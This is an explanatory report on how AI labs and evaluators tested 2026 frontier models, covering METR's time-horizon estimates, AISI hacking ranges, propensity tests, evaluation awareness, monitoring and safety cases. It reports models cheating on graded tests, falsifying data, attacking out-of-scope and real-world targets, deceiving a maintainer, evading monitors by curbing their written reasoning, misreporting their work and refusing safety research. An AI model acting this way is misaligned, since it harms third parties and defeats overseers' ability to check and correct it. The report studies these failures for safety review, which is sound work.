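METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way before OpenAI released it in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, so METR was well placed to elicit the model's abilities. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended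 on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has some justification, but none solves the problem. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may give too low a figure. Counting it as a success credits the model with software work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

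METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable judgement, but it gave the release less independent support than a successful measurement would have. Arguing from a trend is also least reliable when a model breaks the trend, and AISI had found only weeks earlier that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially outperformed the trend it had measured for hacking tasks.

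### When a test runs out of difficult tasks

Cheating was only part of METR's difficulty. To measure what a model can do, a test needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it does not. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this was a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

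A test on which models get nearly everything right is called saturated. It can still show that a model has an ability, but not how much further the ability goes, or whether the next model is more dangerous than this one. Only six tasks in AISI's main hacking set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI keeps this test usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It admits that the limit understates what they can do, but without it the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Evaluators therefore have to choose between a measure they can compare over the years and one that captures a model's full ability, which is more important for a safety review.

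The obvious remedy is a harder test, and AISI spent five months building one, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company with sensitive research and much better protection than The Last Ones. AISI did not deliberately include a route through it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

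Two models solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

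The test had weaknesses that made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several: a mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, one important Windows defence was switched off, and nobody was watching for intruders. These conditions limit what the results show about real companies. But AISI also thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The models may therefore be able to do more in the same conditions.

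Some tests are still hard enough to show further improvement. Irregular gave Astra challenges on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 39% of those rated hard and none of those rated elite. But tests like these take skilled people a long time to build, and Zero Energy was useful only once.

Models' performance in real work could be another source of evidence about what they can do. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that tests like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in the messier conditions of a real company.

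Naam's case is strong on how much useful work AI will do, but less helpful for assessing dangerous abilities. Employees do not ask a model to attack a bank or design a pathogen, so records of their work contain few examples of either. Success rates in ordinary work also describe typical performance, whereas safety reviewers need to know what a determined person could get out of the model. And the evidence builds up only as people use the model. A company can collect some of it through internal use before release, but by then it has already taken the risks of internal deployment.

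Reviewers also have to rely on expert judgement, since somebody has to decide what a result in a simulated network means for real ones. In these cases, though, the experts predicted poorly. AISI's specialists underestimated the models, expecting Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. In biology, experts and experienced forecasters overestimated them, predicting that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. Because the errors went in both directions, a reviewer cannot correct for them simply by adding a fixed margin of caution.

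## Testing what a model tends to do

When GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated company in Zero Energy, it was following AISI's instructions, so the test measured capability. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave the agents the single objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems, with no advice on how to do it. In another AISI test, Astra was given a hacking exercise, and in some runs it attacked outside software projects that were not part of the exercise. Those attacks are evidence of propensity because nobody had asked for them.

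Propensity tests measure how often a model misbehaves without being told to, and under what conditions. Unlike capability testers, propensity testers have to avoid pushing the model, because a model that deceives someone on instruction has shown only that it is able to. Propensity matters more as models improve, because once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to carry out a serious attack, it has to rely on safeguards and on the model not attempting one.

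### Building an opening for misbehaviour

To build such a test, an evaluator sets a realistic task, puts an obstacle in the way and leaves an improper route past it. The model also needs an acceptable option, such as stopping or asking the user for permission. The instructions never suggest the improper route. The evaluator runs the scenario many times and counts how often the model takes the improper route.

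OpenAI ran several tests of this kind on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that normally surround the models. The figures for blocked tasks and planted answers are for the highest reasoning setting.

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning or "access denied" error blocks an office task | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task, with a second copy of the answer planted in a system outside the task | Attacking that system | 55.4% | 0% |
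| A message board carries instructions to act improperly | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office software with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI chose the hardest hacking tasks and kept revising the message-board test to draw out bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models, though a rate of zero applies only to the temptation tested. Astra, for example, left the planted answers alone but tried to bypass about a fifth of the warnings, most of which concerned low-stakes matters.

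Small changes to a scenario can alter the result. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When Apollo's prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.015%, but that limit applies only to that task with that explanation, and users rarely explain the consequences of sloppy work.

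AISI tests models for sabotage by giving them safety research to do as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research. A refusal may be a problem in itself, and it gives the evaluator no evidence about how the model would have done the work. In AISI's later tests, Astra rarely refused, and AISI found no sabotage either.

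### Reading transcripts and written reasoning

To count failures, evaluators have to decide what happened. A model that deleted a file may have made a mistake, misread the instructions or tried to hide something. Evaluators therefore read the transcript, which records the model's actions, its tools' replies and, where the developer allows it, its chain of thought.

There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so other models read most of them. OpenAI's monitor grades each case from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 means the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says level 4 has come up only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

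Searches like this can miss serious cases. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real companies' systems. The search had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found a fourth incident only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

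Written reasoning is most valuable when a model's actions are ambiguous. Failing a test on purpose may look exactly like an honest failure, and the reasoning may be the only evidence of intent. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts and better able to control what its reasoning contained. In one test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning, and it sometimes escaped the monitor that way. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which limits the problem for now. Still, an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence than one from an older model.

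### When the model recognises the test

Propensity tests are meant to measure what a model does when it believes the situation is real, so they are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Test environments contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity.

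Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" a lower score than a confident one such as "they're testing how I respond". OpenAI also distinguishes a model that only reasons about how it will be graded from one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI admits that identifying the second kind relies on interpreting the reasoning, which can't establish cause.

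Models' awareness of being tested has also complicated attempts to train bad behaviour away. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

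A year later, remarks about being tested were more common in models' outputs. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

A worked example shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is badly behaved. Suppose also that a badly behaved model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and that a well-behaved model never does. If a is the share of tests that the bad model recognises, then the chance that the model is bad after one clean result is:

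0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9)

If the bad model recognises 90% of tests, this chance is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing from the test. If it recognises 20%, the chance falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance the model is bad after one clean result | After ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% |
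| 90% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 9.1% |

Ten results help a great deal in this calculation because each test is another chance to fool the bad model. But if the tests all share a giveaway, such as a fictional company with an implausible name, the model may recognise them all, and the reviewers learn little more from ten tests than from one.

Real misbehaviour is also much rarer than the example assumes. Suppose a bad model misbehaves in only one in a thousand of the situations it believes are real. Tests it recognises effectively drop out of the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching it misbehaving at least once, evaluators need about 3,750 runs if it recognises 20% of tests, and about 30,000 if it recognises 90%.

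Apollo's 50.6% can't simply be used as the value of *a* in the formula, because a model may mention a possible test and behave as it would have anyway, or recognise a test without writing that down. The figure does suggest that recognition is too common to ignore, and it helps explain why Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as reassuring.

### Attacks nobody asked for

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in a routine capability test, with 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities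 to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to rule out such behavior in any of them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

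The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But the instructions did not specifically forbid using the internet in other ways or deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it went outside its limits.

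AISI's test conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers, and AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner. But some agents went outside the task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. Models also behaved very differently when given the same opportunity. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

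AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Researchers recreated the situation in simulation and gave the model a summary of its work so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked whether going ahead would do harm. When they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the model reasoned wrongly about the target, it always treated people described as real as simulated, never the reverse. An honest mistake would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern.

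*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results for models from other developers.

AISI used the incident to design a propensity test for Astra before its release. It placed the model in very difficult simulated hacking exercises, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models supplied all the responses from the simulated internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

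Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. These supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's system card, published earlier, gives a different figure for Astra's out-of-scope behaviour in this evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The gap is a reason not to put much weight on the exact rate. When AISI made it more explicit that the internet was off limits, the system card's figure fell to 2 of 500 runs.

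Clear instructions therefore prevented most of the attacks, but a user can't list everything an agent must not do. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra respected limits much better than Sol. A tendency can be strong in one scenario and absent in another. OpenAI's planted-answer test gave the model two particular systems to attack, while AISI's test gave it a whole simulated internet. A reviewer with only OpenAI's results would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

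Evaluation awareness can also be an excuse for a bad result. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. OpenAI notes in its system card that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. This is a fair objection, but Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Reviewers therefore have reason to investigate bad behaviour in a test the model recognised, even though good behaviour in such a test proves little.

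### Getting better evidence

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how reliably models tell evaluations from real use and how easily they detect a given test. Evaluators could use it to discard the most obvious tests or give them less weight. But more realistic tests can also be more dangerous. The internet connection that made AISI's July test more realistic was also how real people became targets.

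OpenAI tried to get realism without this risk by replaying old work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at level 3 or above. In one flagged ending, Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read messages without asking. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

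Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios but more often than the 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than a contrived scenario could provide, although the models may have recognised some tests without mentioning them. Replaying only the last turn is also a poor way to find behaviour that develops over days of work.

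Another remedy is to rely on records of real use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let agents based on Mythos Preview work widely inside the company. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged access and continuous monitoring. Because these records exist only once the model is in use, relying on them works best when early use is limited and someone can stop the model quickly.

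A third approach is to study the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. If researchers could find a pattern that reliably appears when a model recognises a test, they could detect this awareness even when the model doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. They could also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. But it is hard to know what a pattern represents. It might track fictional settings in general, and suppressing it might change behaviour for reasons unrelated to test awareness. OpenAI is investigating monitors based on internal activity because it expects to lose much of its confidence in its current monitors if written reasoning keeps getting less informative.

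Access to training data would also help evaluators tell whether a model did well on a propensity test because it had trained on something very similar. OpenAI says it built the tests of blocked actions and warnings after Astra had finished training, and that it did not create training tasks to match the planted-answer test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. With the training data and the dates, an outside evaluator could check these claims and choose scenarios unlike anything the model had seen. The records could also show whether training had rewarded the model for thinking about its graders, a habit that OpenAI says became slightly more common as Astra's training went on. They would not show how the model behaves in a new situation, so evaluators would still have to test that.

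## From test results to a decision to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. By the end of September 2026, it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the newer model was less honest and more likely to exceed its authority. Neither decision rested on capability scores alone. Before releasing a model, a developer also has to judge how well the safeguards work, who should get access, whether the weights are secure, how quickly it could stop or withdraw the model, and how much risk is acceptable.

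### Safeguards, access and withdrawal

In a safeguard test, testers try to get the protected model to give forbidden help. OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would be weak protection. If every new attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only eight attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding.

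Developers therefore add further layers, such as classifiers. If a model fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%, only about 0.4% get past both (0.085 × 0.05), provided the two fail independently. But a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too. If the classifier catches only half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, about 4% get through, ten times as many. Testers have to attack all the layers together, because multiplying the separate failure rates can greatly underestimate the share of harmful requests that get through.

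Monitors need to be attacked in the same way. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A reviewer should not count a fix as evidence of safety until someone has tried to break it.

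Restricting Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers adds protection, because a given failure rate matters less when fewer people can exploit the failures. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI expected these restrictions to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by the defenders it wants to help.

None of this helps if someone steals the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation for Astra and similar models. A list of security measures is weaker evidence than an account of what happened when skilled attackers tried to get past them.

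A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. OpenAI did so with the unreleased research model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a downloadable model in July 2025, he said that published weights "can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

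Even on a company's own servers, noticing and checking a problem can take much longer than stopping the model. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But under rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone ordered it to stop.

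### Total risk and added risk

A developer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR (2025) describes a framework in which a company compares its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, weighs how well its protections work, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI's equivalent standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase contains no number, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the release.

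They could also disagree about which risk to measure. Total risk is the chance of harm once the model is available. Added risk is the difference that the release makes:

added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose the chance of a severe AI-assisted attack this year is 4%, and releasing a new model would raise it to 5%. The total risk is 5% and the added risk is one percentage point. If four more releases each add another point, the total reaches 9%, even though reviewers who compared each model with the one before it reported an increase of only one point each time.

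The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. According to ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a moving baseline. It notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release and had been judged by Anthropic to pose very low alignment risk.

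Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for a single decision. Refusing to release Opus 5 would have prevented little misuse if the same people could turn to Fable 5. But the comparison carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment, and two developers with equally capable models could each call the risk added by their own model negligible because the other's is available. A fixed baseline avoids these problems, but it gradually becomes outdated as the available tools improve, so it may attribute to a new model dangers that older tools already pose.

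Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria keep the list short, but the "net new" test, which requires added risk, could exclude a familiar harm that AI makes much more common. A review needs to measure both added risk, which helps a developer decide on one release, and total risk, which shows whether protections across society are keeping up.

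### Whether a model can be safe in itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think this assumption underlies much of the work on AI safety, including heavy spending on testing before release, attempts to restrict open models, and the search for an amount of training computation above which governments should step in.

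The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Whether a model's help causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.
2. The model usually sees only the request, which may look the same from an honest user and a criminal.
3. So nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone.

Hacking is a good example of this. A security engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a browser and a thief who wants to exploit it might both ask a model to find it, and the correct answer is the same for both. Helping everyone would make the model more useful to thieves, but it would be less useful to defenders if it refused everyone. OpenAI's decision to vary access by user is more or less what this argument supports.

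*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published two months later, accepts some of this but rejects the blanket conclusion. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or where it is used, and that the best point to intervene must be judged case by case.

A stronger reply is that some abilities are dangerous in nearly any setting a developer could realistically expect. Designing a new pathogen, for example, has few ordinary uses, and one malicious user who succeeded could cause a catastrophe. If millions of people can use the model, at least one of them will probably have bad intentions. The harm still depends on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a dangerous setting is so likely that the ability itself is a good guide to the risk.

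The two sides disagree mainly about how much control a developer has over the conditions in which its model is used. A company that hosts its own model can check identities, watch for misuse and close accounts, so it can reasonably offer a dangerous ability to some people and not to others. Once the weights are published or stolen, the company controls almost nothing, and what the model can do becomes the best available measure of the danger.

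The Hugging Face attack complicates the argument, because no user intended harm. The setting mattered, since the agents ran without the usual monitors and protections, but the tendency to go outside the task came from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "this model is safe" is an incomplete statement. That doesn't make tests of the model a poor use of money, because a reviewer needs to know which tendencies the model brings to each setting.

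### A worked safety case

A safety case brings these judgements together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case has a main claim, sub-claims that together support it, evidence for each sub-claim, and assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case still requires a decision about what risk is acceptable.

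Suppose the main claim is that releasing GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers, without its most advanced cyber functions, creates no unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm. OpenAI's published evidence could support that claim as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attackers cannot get the strongest help | 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreaks, plus classifiers and restricted access | Real attackers will not find a method that testers missed | 8.5% of the test requests got past the refusals |
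| B. Astra does not launch attacks by itself | No attacks in OpenAI's planted-answer test | Behaviour in that test carries over to other situations | Attacks outside the task in 60 of 499 UK AISI runs |
| C. Monitors would stop an attack in time | In OpenAI's retrospective tests, its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack | Astra's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing | Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to carry out sabotage |
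| D. Nobody can steal the weights | Encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation | OpenAI has found the important weaknesses | In July, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems |

For the main claim to hold, A and D must both be true, and so must at least one of B and C:

A and D and (B or C)

The monitors need to work only if Astra sometimes attacks something unprompted. AISI's result weakens B, so the case depends more heavily on C. But C is also weakened by OpenAI's finding that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

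OpenAI could reply that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers instructed it to, and that nobody has shown it doing so by choice. That defence is reasonable, but it supports C by relying on Astra's good intentions, which B was meant to establish. If both sub-claims depend on the model being well behaved, the monitors are not the independent second layer they appear to be in the table. Readers would have missed this problem in a list of test scores, because each score looks respectable on its own.

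A safety case can still mislead, because its writer chooses the sub-claims and can leave out an awkward one. For example, the table above does not cover accidents inside a customer's network or what happens when thousands of copies of Astra work together. Someone who wants the case to fail should therefore read it before the people who approve the release do.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

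On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of ability.

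The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains it, and how monitors watch it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
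4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

Some of the technical conditions address problems with propensity tests. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate that would block further progress. Automated graders would not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that pleases them. But *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A good case for continuing a training run would therefore not justify releasing the resulting model.

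OpenAI extended the approach within two months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's alignment as its access widens. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing shared standards under which every company would prove it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of ability. They left open how anyone would enforce the standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

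In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the September proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. The proposal's most serious weakness is that the same company writes the case, the dissent and the verdict. The veto is a safeguard if its holders are willing to use it, and the dissent report depends on staff who feel free to criticise a senior colleague's project.

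Around the time of the proposal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's dissent reports will be less candid if remaining staff believe the researchers.

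### Three decisions in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and that it expanded testing. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results, together with the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, convinced OpenAI that Astra had crossed the threshold.

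That evidence led OpenAI to restrict the strongest cyber functions. It based the release of the rest of the model on the improved refusals, the monitoring and the alignment tests. OpenAI's leadership made the decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the company's *Preparedness Framework* gives a board committee oversight of such decisions. The restriction was well supported, but the wider release depended more on OpenAI's own alignment tests, which AISI's results had called into question.

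For Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, the wording of a threshold mattered as much as any test score. Anthropic treated the model as having reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, CB-2. CB-2 previously covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had reworded it so that a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new wording looks harder to meet, although Anthropic calls it a clarification, because a model could help an expert team a lot without being able to replace its best member.

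Under that wording, the decision rested on Anthropic's own judgement that Opus 5.5 could not replace such specialists from start to finish. "CB-2 not reached" therefore does not mean that the model gives experts little help. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists escalation to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases. This is a check on the decision, but not an independent one.

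OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, not because the model had crossed a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the concerns to the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's leadership has the formal power to approve or reject a release.

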